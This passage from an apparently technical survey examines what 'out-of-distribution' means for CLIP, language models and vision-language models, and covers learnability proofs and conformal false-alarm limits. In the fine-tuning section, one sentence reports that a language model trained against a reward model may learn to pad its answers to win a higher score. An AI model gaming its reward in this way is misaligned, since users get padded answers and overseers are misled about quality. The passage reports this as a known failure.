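For images, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such deviations in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* CLIP does well on sketches and other artistic renditions, which researchers had long treated as OOD for networks trained on ImageNet photographs. Many took this as evidence that CLIP handles unfamiliar images well. The study tested whether these images were unfamiliar to CLIP, using LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that others had used to train an open version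 of CLIP.

The measure is the similarity between a test image $t$ and its nearest neighbour in the training set $\mathcal{D}$:

$$s(t)=\max_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\;\frac{g(t)\cdot g(x)}{\lVert g(t)\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert}$$

Here $g$ gives the features a CLIP network computes for an image, and a similarity of 1 means that the two feature vectors point in the same direction. By this measure, 3.1% of the sketches had near duplicates in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% had them in the ImageNet training set. CLIP correctly labelled 35% of the sketches whose nearest neighbour had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a similarity close to 1.

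Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP without the similar images to test whether those images caused the good results. For each test image, they found its nearest neighbour in ImageNet and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the test image than that neighbour. The remaining data were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet was. The table gives the percentage of images the retrained models labelled correctly.

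| Training data | Ordinary photographs | Sketches | Mixed renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| The same without 8.3 million images close to the sketches | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| The same without 12.4 million images close to any of six test sets | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

CLIP kept most of its accuracy when close matches to the test images were removed from its training data. Based on results from networks trained only on ImageNet, a model with 68.3% accuracy on photographs would be expected to reach about 14% on sketches, but CLIP reached 44.8%. The researchers concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's performance. They also noted that, for a sketch of a dog, their procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals.

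A second study by several of the same researchers, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of a 200-million-image version of LAION, or about 16 million images, and at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They still made up at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset from the 2023 study.

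They then trained CLIP on datasets of equal size with different shares of renditions, and tested it on images whose style they had checked. The table again gives the percentage of images labelled correctly.

| 57 million training images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
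| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

On most rendition test sets, the model trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate as one trained on a random sample of the same size. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates an illusion of OOD generalization, although they acknowledge that CLIP generalizes slightly from photographs to renditions.

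The two results are compatible. Removing the near copies of a sketch does little harm, while removing nearly all drawings more than halves the accuracy on drawings. So a cartoon cat may have no close neighbour in the corpus even though its style is well represented there. Nearest-neighbour similarity would understate how well the corpus covers such an image.

Style is harder to measure than distance because someone has to decide where a style ends. For this reason, the 2023 study did not try to remove all sketches. It was unclear whether a tattoo, or a small drawing on an object in a photograph, should count. The 2024 study used texture to decide, but its strictest settings left 64% of LAION in neither group. Those settings were chosen so that 98% of the images classified as natural would be natural, so about a million of the 57 million may not be. This would make the measured drop slightly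 too small.

### The pretraining data of language models

With text, researchers often don't even have the training corpus to search. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models, describes a workaround. Developers usually disclose when their training data end, so a tester can collect texts published after that date and count them as OOD. Testers need a new set when the next model trains on newer data. A later date also doesn't make a text unusual, since this week's football report may read much like last year's.

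Other researchers try to infer from the model whether a text was in its corpus. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) proposes a method based on gradients, the quantities used to adjust a network in training, and compares it with older ones such as perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or parts of words), perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

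A lower value suggests that the model has met the text before, although a repetitive text can score low too.

Knowing the corpus would not be enough to predict how well a model can handle an input either. *Feedback Friction* (2025), a study of how language models respond to corrections, found no clear correlation between accuracy on factual questions and how often the answer words occur in the training data. It suggests that word counts miss the quality and context of that data.

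*Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) calls defining OOD inputs for a language model "generally very difficult, if not impossible", unless the definition refers to a specific application. It gives two reasons: the training corpora are so large that nobody can say precisely what they leave out, and the models generate text instead of choosing from fixed classes.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) defines distribution shift relative to a task. It counts a prompt as shifted if the wording changes, for example through typos or another language variety, while the steps needed to solve the task stay the same. The paper doesn't use the training distribution as its reference because researchers often cannot access it and, even if they could, would not know which features of a text the model uses.

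#### A model that had never seen a typo

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided these problems by training their own model, a small version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters, on 650 million tokens of TinyStories. They expected this collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 to contain no typos. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo cannot change how a word is split into tokens. A story with typos is therefore about as clear a case of OOD text as one can construct.

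In one experiment, researchers added one typo to each of a chosen share of the words in a network's input. The network represents the text at each position as 512 numbers. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few features from a set of 4,096. The number of different features in use rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words. When every word had a typo, the sixth layer used nearly 30% more features than for clean text.

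Suresh and colleagues combine this effect with the autoencoder's error in a single score:

$$F(x)=\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

A high score means the input is unfamiliar. Here $x$ is the network's internal activity, $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and $s$ is the median error on the autoencoder's training data. Each feature's strength $z_i$ has a weight that depends on $p_i$, the share of training examples in which the feature is active. A feature active in 1% of examples has a weight of log 99, or about 4.6, and one active in half of them has a weight of zero.

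They also put typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and gave them to larger models.

| Model | Accuracy on clean questions | Accuracy with typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

Web text is full of typos, so these drops are not evidence that typos are OOD for the larger models. GPT-5-thinking-nano lost accuracy even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typo. Accuracy also doesn't fall in proportion to the number of typos. GPT-4o mini lost about 7 points with typos in 5% of the words, and only 6 more when the share rose to 75%.

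The reference distribution also differs between the two experiments. The small model's autoencoder was trained on the same stories as the model, while Llama's was an existing one trained on a million chatbot conversations. A score computed with Llama's autoencoder would measure how unusual a text is among chats rather than in Llama's pretraining data.

Training a model from scratch on known data gives a clean test, as the typo and rendition experiments show. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* notes this advantage, but also that training large models for such tests is expensive.

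### The data used for fine-tuning

Developers who adapt a pretrained model know which examples they used, and many treat those examples as the in-distribution (ID) data. According to *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023), the usual practice for text is to fine-tune a language model on the ID data, or train it further on them, and then apply a detector to the features the model computes for each sentence.

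*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) also uses the pretrained model. It computes a likelihood ratio, the probability of a text under the fine-tuned model divided by its probability under the pretrained one. If fine-tuning on customers' questions to a bank makes "my card is blocked" a thousand times more probable and a line from a recipe less probable, the first text counts as familiar and the second as unfamiliar. The pretrained model stands in for the unknown source of OOD text. The paper argues that unfamiliar texts will at least be meaningful language, whereas a source that made all strings of characters equally likely would produce almost only gibberish.

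A fine-tuned network also retains much of what it learned in pretraining. If a developer adapts a network pretrained on ImageNet to tell cats from dogs, the fine-tuning photographs contain no foxes, but the network has already learned from photographs of several kinds of fox. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studies such inputs, which it calls PT-OOD, for "pre-trained OOD". They belong to none of the classes in the developer's task but resemble the pretraining data.

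They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer. Some networks had been pretrained on labelled images, and others were self-supervised, meaning they were pretrained on the same images without labels. The table shows results for one network design, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and maximum softmax probability as the score. Images from iSUN, a low-resolution dataset, look unlike those in ImageNet. The ImageNet-30 images are held out from ImageNet, so they were not in the pretraining data but resemble images that were.

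| Pretraining method | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, iSUN | AUROC, ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 75.7% | 0.752 | 0.895 |
| iBOT (self-supervised) | 78.5% | 0.788 | 0.555 |
| DINO (self-supervised) | 76.5% | 0.782 | 0.566 |

The self-supervised networks were slightly better at classification and at detecting iSUN, but hardly better than guessing at detecting ImageNet-30. When the energy score was used with MoCo v2, a third self-supervised method, the AUROC on ImageNet-30 fell to 0.349, so the detector usually scored the OOD images as more familiar than the ID ones.

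The study attributes the difference to how the features are arranged. Pretraining with labels pulls images of one class into a tight group, which usually falls outside the regions that the new last layer assigns to its own classes. Self-supervised pretraining spreads the images out, so some fall inside those regions. But the networks pretrained with labels had already learned the classes used in the test, and they might lose their advantage on familiar-looking objects that were never labeled.

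As a remedy, Miyai and colleagues propose ignoring the new last layer and measuring how far an image's pretrained features are from those of the fine-tuning images. The fine-tuning images are still the reference, but the score uses the network's ability to tell individual images apart.

Because large models often go through more than two stages of training, Wang and colleagues define OOD separately for each stage, including pretraining, instruction tuning and preference tuning. A coding request in an unusual format may be ID for pretraining but OOD for instruction tuning. If the model fails on it, the cause is probably trouble following the instruction rather than missing knowledge, so adding more programming text to the pretraining corpus would be the wrong remedy.

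The relevant distribution can even change during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this for reward models, which learn from people's comparisons of responses and then score new responses from a language model being trained to score higher. As the language model changes, it may produce responses unlike any that people compared, which Zhao calls the analogue of covariate shift in alignment. For example, if people had preferred detailed answers to terse ones that left out important qualifications, the reward model might learn to favour length, and the language model would then learn to pad its answers.

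### A list of class names

CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning. One part turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a text such as "a photo of a cat", and the similarity of the two lists measures how well the image and text match. To build a cat-and-dog classifier, a user only has to supply the two names, and CLIP chooses the one that matches the image better.

A simple detector can use the highest similarity as its score. Suppose the user sets the threshold at 0.27, and a photograph of a fox gets these similarities:

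| Label | Similarity to the fox photograph |
|---|---|
| cat | 0.21 |
| dog | 0.24 |
| fox | 0.31 |

With the labels "cat" and "dog", the highest similarity is 0.24 and the detector flags the photograph of the fox. If the user adds the label "fox", the highest similarity rises to 0.31 and the detector accepts the photograph. The correct decision also changes from OOD to ID, although the photograph and the model stay the same.

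The 2024 survey by Miyai and colleagues defines OOD detection with CLIP as detecting images that belong to none of the classes the user has named. The survey holds that CLIP's knowledge is so broad that whether an image is OOD does not depend on CLIP's pretraining data or ability to generalize. Under this definition, a detector may have only a few ID images to learn from, or none.

The survey presents this as a departure from both older definitions, including Yang and colleagues' definition, which covers inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". But "does not want to" arguably covers the fox already, because CLIP can recognize a fox but a user who lists only cats and dogs doesn't want it to.

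A list of class names is easy to write down and doesn't require access to the corpus. It also settles whether the cartoon cat is in-distribution, since a cartoon of a cat belongs to the class "cat". But names can be vague. A user who writes "cat" may or may not mean to include lions, and a photograph may show a dog and a fox together.

A more serious weakness is that a user can list classes the model hasn't learned. If the list contains "Denison barb", the small fish from the ImageNet errors, a photograph of one counts as ID even if the model can't recognize the fish. The list only specifies what the user wants classified. A chatbot has no list of classes, so applying the definition to it requires first deciding what counts as a class.

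### What the model has learned well

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, reject using a list of classes to define what is in-distribution (ID) for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They argue that these models can handle an open-ended range of concepts, which makes the boundary between ID and OOD ill-defined, and that nobody can verify that a category was absent from training. They instead ask whether the model has sufficiently learned an image's content.

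They count an object in an image as OOD if it is so marginal to the scene that captions seldom mention it, or if its unusual form hides the features people normally recognize it by. A cup in the background of a street photograph can be OOD for the first reason, and even a cat can be OOD for the second if it is mostly hidden under a sofa.

To find such objects automatically, Lin and colleagues start from pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely a description $c$ becomes once one has seen the image $x$:

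$$\text{PMI}(x,c)=\log\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}=\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c)}$$

If a description fits 1% of all images but has a 20% chance of fitting this one, the value is log 20, or about 3. They show that an ideally trained model of CLIP's kind gives each pair of image and description a score $S(x,c)$ equal to a constant times this value, plus a term that depends only on the image. An object is OOD if

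$$S(x,c)<T\qquad\text{or}\qquad S(x,c)<\max_{c'\neq c}S(x,c')$$

The first condition flags objects that match the image weakly, and the second flags objects that some other description outranks.

Both conditions are cruder than the theory behind them. The extra term cancels when we rank descriptions of the same image, but not when we apply a single threshold $T$ to different images. If the competing descriptions include other objects in the image, at most one object per image can satisfy the second condition.

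The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains a traffic light. The images come from four collections of everyday and street scenes. Two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored the objects. In 22,000 of the questions, only one model flagged the object. Both models flagged it in the other 18,000, which form the hard set.

Ten vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, all did worse on the hard set than on in-distribution items. Most lost 20% to 30% in accuracy, and GPT-4o lost 26%. The errors were often missed objects. LLaVA-NeXT and DeepSeek-VL found fewer than half of the objects they were asked about in the hard set. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the hard set by about 10% for three models, including Gemini.

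#### Are the items really out-of-distribution?

Lin and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence. They applied the same selection rules to a set of training images and searched for matching image-text pairs in the training data of 50 open models. For 49 of the models, the overlap was at most 5%. They also used a statistical test to show that the benchmark items are distributed like that set of training images. The training data of closed models are unavailable, so for those they relied on the drop in accuracy, which was similar to that of the open models.

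The overlap figures are the strongest evidence, but they need a comparison, because an ordinary new photograph of a cat would also have few matches. Extending the result from 49 of 50 models to at least 89% of all such models requires the 50 to be independent, but many developers use the same large collections. Some of the benchmark's images also come from the validation set of COCO, which Lin and colleagues themselves list among the usual training data of these models.

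The drop in accuracy on OODBench is weak evidence that the images are unfamiliar to the models, because the benchmark's rules picked objects that CLIP and BLIP-2 match poorly to their images, which made a drop likely. Small or hidden objects are hard for most models, and they can appear in images from a familiar source. OODBench is good evidence that vision-language models overlook inconspicuous objects, which matters for a self-driving car, but it doesn't separate unfamiliar images from difficult ones.

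#### Familiarity inside a language model

Similar measures exist for text. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a statement such as one about where a city lies, and averages the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens naming the object of the statement:

$$\text{familiarity}=\frac{p_1+p_2+\dots+p_m}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of those tokens, and $p_1$ to $p_m$ are their probabilities, each given the text before it. This average can differ sharply from perplexity. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of one statement the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02, and those of another 0.02, 0.5 and 0.5. Both statements have a perplexity of about 5.8. If the last token names the object, the familiarity is 0.02 for the first statement and 0.5 for the second. In the paper's experiments, unfamiliar synthetic statements often changed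 the models' earlier judgements more than fictional statements did.

After its word counts failed to predict performance, *Feedback Friction* used the model's own accuracy as a measure of familiarity. It asked Llama 3.3 each question 100 times and recorded how often the answer was right. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) measures familiarity before the model answers. It asks in Polish who a person is or what a place is, and trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at the last token of the question. The method worked on several families of models, but the paper notes that this doesn't show that they represent familiarity in the same way.

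Defining in-distribution inputs as those the model has learned well requires no access to the training corpus, and it tracks something users care about. But this definition describes the model's ability rather than the source of the data. If accuracy is the measure, inputs that the model often gets wrong count as OOD, and OOD detection becomes a form of failure detection. An ordinary cat photograph that the model labels "dog" would then be OOD, even if the training set contained hundreds of photographs like it.

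### The normal traffic of one deployment

Dong and colleagues think OOD can be defined once a language model has a particular task. They suggest that, in practice, OOD inputs are those that are irrelevant to the main task or deviate significantly from normal inputs. For a bank's customer-service assistant, a request for a poem would be OOD, even if the model's pretraining data included many poems.

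An operator could measure this by collecting ordinary requests, converting them into feature vectors and flagging any new request that lies far from all of them. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails package already converts each request to a vector and looks up the most similar entries in a stored set of expected requests, though it uses the result mainly to decide how the assistant should respond. Explicit OOD checks seem to be less common. Dong and colleagues compare six such packages and credit only Guardrails AI with handling OOD inputs.

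This reference is the easiest to observe, because the operator has the records. Using it is like a bank comparing a payment with the customer's earlier ones, and it has the same weaknesses. A new service has no records. Normal traffic changes with the season, the news and the users, so the detector needs regular updates. If attackers send enough requests while the operator is collecting data, their requests become part of the normal traffic.

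How often a request appears in the traffic is also a poor guide to whether the model can handle it, since a rare request may be easy and a common one too hard. Wang and colleagues treat deployment as its own distribution, which generally differs from the data of every training stage. They call a deployment open-ended if nobody can list or bound the possible shifts in advance, and argue that no method whose coverage was fixed at design time can cover it.

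### Ill-defined, or missing a reference?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes CLIP on photographs of cats and dogs for an app whose users upload pictures of their pets, many of them cartoons. Three of the six test images get these labels.

| Reference distribution | Cartoon cat | Fox | Ordinary cat labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | ID | ID | ID |
| Fine-tuning photographs | OOD | OOD | ID |
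| The labels "cat" and "dog" | ID | OOD | ID |
| What the model has learned well | ID, if the model recognizes cartoon cats | ID, if the model recognizes foxes | OOD |
| The app's normal traffic | ID | OOD | ID |

This disagreement could mean that the concept no longer works. Lin and colleagues call category-based definitions ill-posed for vision-language models, and Dong and colleagues doubt that a general definition for language models is possible. They have a good case against using the phrase "out of distribution" on its own. Nobody can settle whether the fox is OOD for CLIP without specifying what to compare the fox with.

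On the other view, the question makes sense once the reference is specified. Wang and colleagues write "OOD with respect to stage k" and count an input as OOD for the whole model if it is OOD for some stage that matters to the task. The 2024 definition by Miyai and colleagues uses a list of names as the reference, and Farquhar and Gal had already asked researchers to state which kind of shift they mean. The table supports this view, since most of its entries are clear once a row is chosen. Small classifiers needed a reference too, but there was usually only one candidate, so researchers could leave it unstated.

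The second view is more convincing, but a definition must also specify how to compare an input with the reference. Wang and colleagues require an input to be unlikely under the reference "in some specified sense", such as having a low density or lying outside an estimate of the support, and an input can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other. The 2023 and 2024 studies of CLIP used nearly the same corpus as their reference, but one measured distance to the nearest image and the other measured style. They reached opposite conclusions about whether CLIP's results on sketches came from familiar data.

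Wang and colleagues call a distribution unobservable if no sample of it is available, which is often true of the pretraining data of commercial models. Saying that an input is "OOD with respect to the pretraining data" is then meaningful, but nobody outside the company can check it. A developer without access to that data can still test a detector against the fine-tuning data, the list of classes or the recorded traffic, and report which one they used.

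## What can be guaranteed about inputs nobody foresaw?

A benchmark result describes how a detector handles the unfamiliar inputs in that benchmark. Researchers need a proof to guarantee anything about inputs nobody has collected, and the proof has to start from assumptions about which inputs could occur. They have proved that no detector works against every possible kind of unfamiliar input. They have also found conditions under which detection is possible, and a way to limit false alarms without knowing anything about the unfamiliar inputs.

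### What "learnable" means

In learning theory, a task is learnable if some algorithm gets as close as we like to the best available classifier given enough training examples, whatever distribution the examples come from. Ordinary classification is learnable if the set of available classifiers is not too flexible. Theorists measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers can divide into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for some sets of three points but for no set of four, so their VC dimension is three.

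Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, extend the idea to detectors. The algorithm trains on $n$ ID examples $S$ and produces a classifier $A(S)$. The test inputs come from a mixture $D$ in which an unknown share $\alpha$ is OOD. Let $R_D$ be the error rate on that mixture and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of available classifiers. Detection is learnable if

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}R_D(h)\Big]\le\epsilon(n),\qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0$$

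with the same $\epsilon(n)$ for every mixture that the developer considers possible. Because of the subtraction, errors that even the best classifier would make do not count against the algorithm.

Fang and colleagues prove that if every mixture is possible, no algorithm meets this definition, except in the trivial case where all the available classifiers accept and reject the same inputs.

### Why more familiar data does not help

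The proof relies on cases where the two distributions overlap. Suppose inputs have a single feature, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 2 for ID inputs and between 1 and 3 for OOD inputs. A value between 1 and 2 could come from either source. A detector that accepts this range misses half of the OOD inputs, so its error rate is $\alpha/2$. A detector that flags this range raises false alarms on half of the ID inputs, so its error rate is $(1-\alpha)/2$.

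If 10% of inputs are OOD, accepting the range gives an error rate of 5% and flagging it gives 45%. If 90% are OOD, accepting it gives 45% and flagging it gives 5%. The training data look the same in both cases because they contain only ID values. Any compromise, such as flagging half of the range, is at least 20 percentage points worse than the best rule in one of the two cases, however much training data there is.

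Even when ID and OOD inputs never overlap, so that a perfect detector exists, Fang and colleagues show that it can be impossible to learn. They prove that detectors built from standard neural networks can be learned for every non-overlapping pair of ID and OOD distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number is very large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images. A learner that accepts only images it has already seen would satisfy the definition of learnability, but in the worst case it would need a training set of about that size before it stopped rejecting ordinary photographs.

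Other conditions are more realistic. If developers can limit the possible ID distributions to a finite number, detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single classifier comes close to the lowest possible error on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Detection is also learnable if all inputs lie in a bounded region and every OOD input is at least some minimum distance from every ID input. The aeroplane is more likely to meet this distance condition than the fox. Fang and colleagues leave the theory of near OOD inputs as an open question, and conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm".

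### Letting the amount of data vary

The definition above requires one amount of data that is enough for every case. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) calls this uniform learnability and compares it with a weaker requirement, non-uniform learnability, in which the algorithm may draw as many examples as each case needs, provided that it eventually stops with an accurate detector.

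Suppose a developer knows that every OOD input is more than a distance $\tau$ from every ID input. The learner draws a ball of radius $\tau$ around each training example and accepts only inputs inside a ball. No OOD input can be inside one, so there are no missed detections. Its only errors are false alarms on ID inputs outside every ball, and these become rarer as the training set grows.

On a line with $\tau=1$, each ball covers two units. Covering ID inputs spread over 10 units requires at least 5 examples, and covering inputs spread over 10,000 units requires at least 5,000. Some number of examples is enough for any given spread, but that number grows with the spread, so no single number is enough for all of them. If the developer also knows a maximum spread, one number is enough for every spread up to that maximum.

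Since the balls rule out missed detections, a developer can tell whether there is enough training data by measuring false alarms, which requires only fresh ID examples. If too many of those examples fall outside the balls, the developer collects more training data.

This depends on knowing $\tau$, which cannot be determined from ID data. The number of examples needed can also be enormous. Covering a square with sides of 10 units takes at least 32 balls of radius 1. Covering a ten-dimensional cube with the same sides takes at least about 3.9 billion, and neural network features often have hundreds of dimensions.

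Garov and Chaudhuri work out what other assumptions allow:

| Assumption | Enough data exists for each case | One amount is enough for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs do not overlap | no | no |
| They are more than a known distance apart | yes | if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density changes only gradually | yes | if the ID region has a known maximum size |
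| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | not in two or more dimensions | not in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the ID inputs have a density | yes | not in two or more dimensions |

If the ID region is convex, it contains every weighted average of the inputs in it, so the learner can safely accept the convex hull of its training examples. But if nearly all ID inputs lie exactly on the edge of a circle, the hull of a finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so nearly every new ID input causes a false alarm. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density rules out this case, but real images cause similar trouble. Yousefzadeh found that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of the training set.

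The result in the first row of the table disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a set of detectors with finite VC dimension contains a perfect one. The counterexample uses detectors that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly over that range and the OOD source always produces the same unknown number. The training data can rule out only the numbers they contain as candidates for the OOD number. To have a 90% chance of catching it, a detector must reject 90% of the range, and therefore 90% of the ID inputs.

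Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if we assume only that in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs don't overlap, no learner can guarantee an expected error rate below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. If 10% of inputs are OOD, this limit is 9%, while accepting every input gives an error rate of 10%. They suggest that detectors do better in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap between ID and OOD inputs.

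#### Elephants and non-elephants

Learning theorists have studied a closely related problem since the 1980s: learning a category from positive examples alone. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) quotes Leslie Valiant's remark that one may reasonably discuss the distribution of elephants' attributes but prefer not to discuss the distribution of non-elephants' attributes.

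A learner can choose to accept an input only if every rule consistent with the examples would accept it. If the developer knows that the familiar inputs fill an interval, the learner accepts everything between the smallest and largest examples. It then never misses an input from outside the true interval. With 99 examples, the chance that it rejects a new familiar value is at most 2/100, because that value would have to be the smallest or largest of the 100.

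The same strategy does not work for every simple shape. If the familiar inputs fill one side of an unknown straight line, the region that all consistent rules accept can have any number of sides, and the category cannot be learned from positive examples alone, even though rules of this kind have a VC dimension of only three. Here too, the guarantee depends on what the developer knows about the shape of the familiar region.

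### Every score has a blind spot

The results so far concern what an algorithm can learn from a sample. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that even if the detector knows the ID distribution exactly, practically any score does no better than chance on some OOD distributions.

A score reduces an input with many dimensions to a single number, so different inputs can get the same score. If OOD inputs differ from ID inputs but their scores have the same distribution, a threshold that flags 5% of ID inputs also flags 5% of OOD inputs.

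The Gaussian samples rotated onto one axis, described earlier, are such a case for a density score. Jaziri and colleagues extend the proof to show that several different OOD distributions can share one blind spot.

*GradPCA* (2025) similarly states that for every yes-or-no detector, some OOD distribution reduces its performance to random guessing. These proofs rule out a guarantee for all unfamiliar inputs. They don't imply poor results on foxes or aeroplanes, because each distribution is tailored to defeat a particular detector and there is no reason to expect most new objects to resemble it. However, an attacker who knows the scoring function could search for inputs it misses.

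A better model of the ID data does not remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues treated one Glow model as the true source of ID images and trained another on 40,000 of its samples. Using density to detect photographs of celebrities as OOD inputs gave an AUROC of 0.96 with the true model and 0.98 with the imperfect copy.

Even without overlap, a small modelling error can make detection fail. Suppose a source produces a million different images equally often and never produces any of 10,000 images of house numbers. A model that wrongly assigns 1% of the total probability to the house numbers gives each of them a probability of 0.000001, slightly more than it gives each real image. It would still generate realistic images 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues think errors of this kind explain why Glow assigned high likelihoods to images of house numbers.

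### A cap on false alarms

Developers can promise more about familiar inputs, because they have examples of them. Conformal methods turn any detector's score into a p-value that limits how often familiar inputs cause an alarm. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set aside $n$ familiar inputs that the detector did not train on, called the calibration set. For a new input $x$, they count how many calibration inputs $x_i$ have a score at least as low:

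$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\,s(x_i)\le s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The detector flags $x$ if $p(x)\le\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is now the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose $x$ is familiar and exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ inputs is equally likely. This holds if they are all independent draws from one source.
2. If no scores are tied, the score of $x$ is equally likely to take any place $R$ from 1 to $n+1$, counting from the lowest. By definition, $p(x)=R/(n+1)$.
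3. The chance of a false alarm is therefore

$$P(p(x)\le\alpha)=\frac{\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The brackets $\lfloor\;\rfloor$ mean rounding down. Ties can only raise the p-value, so the limit still holds. With 99 calibration inputs and a limit of 5%, the detector flags a new input if its score is among the five lowest of the 100 scores, including its own.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the score. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) notes that how well a detector separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs affects how much it finds but not whether the limit holds. A detector that gave each input a random score would meet the 5% limit but catch only 5% of unfamiliar inputs. The method therefore does not guarantee that few unfamiliar inputs will be missed.

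The limit also applies only to the average false-alarm rate over possible calibration sets, and a developer usually has just one set. The actual rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for 99 calibration inputs and about 0.2 points for 9,999. Bates and colleagues therefore construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but detect somewhat fewer anomalies.

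#### When the familiar inputs change

Exchangeability fails if the familiar inputs seen in use differ from those in the calibration set. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, simulated a 25% change in the scale of the scores, and the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to about 10%. Weighting each calibration input according to how much more common such inputs had become brought the rate back to about 4.5%. But this weighting requires knowing or estimating how the familiar inputs have changed.

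In a test on public data from a particle-physics challenge, researchers calibrated a detector on collisions outside the range of masses where a new particle might appear. Ordinary collisions inside that range scored differently, so the uncorrected p-values suggested an excess of about 46 standard deviations even though there were only ordinary collisions there. Physicists usually claim a discovery at five. An operator can check for this problem on inputs known to be familiar, whose p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

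A limit can also hold overall but not within every group. Araz and Spannowsky simulated six groups whose p-values were valid overall. The average p-value should have been 0.5 in each group, but it was 0.66 in one and 0.33 in another. A cat-and-dog detector could meet its 5% limit overall while flagging a much larger share of the rare breed. Calibrating each group separately fixes this if there are enough examples of each.

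Unfamiliar inputs that end up in the calibration set usually lower the false-alarm rate. In one simulation with 5% contamination, it fell from 5% to about 0.9%. Araz and Spannowsky regard this as failing safe, since it prevents false discoveries. But it also means more missed detections, which is unsafe for a monitor that has to catch dangerous inputs.

### A hundred new inputs in a million

A false-alarm rate within its limit can still produce far too many alarms. In the earlier example, with 100 OOD inputs in every 100,000, about one alarm in fifty was correct. If novel inputs were ten times rarer, at 100 in a million, and the detector still caught 95% of them and flagged 5% of the rest, about one alarm in 500 would be correct.

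| | Novel inputs | Familiar inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 49,995 | 50,090 |
| Accepted | 5 | 949,905 | 949,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

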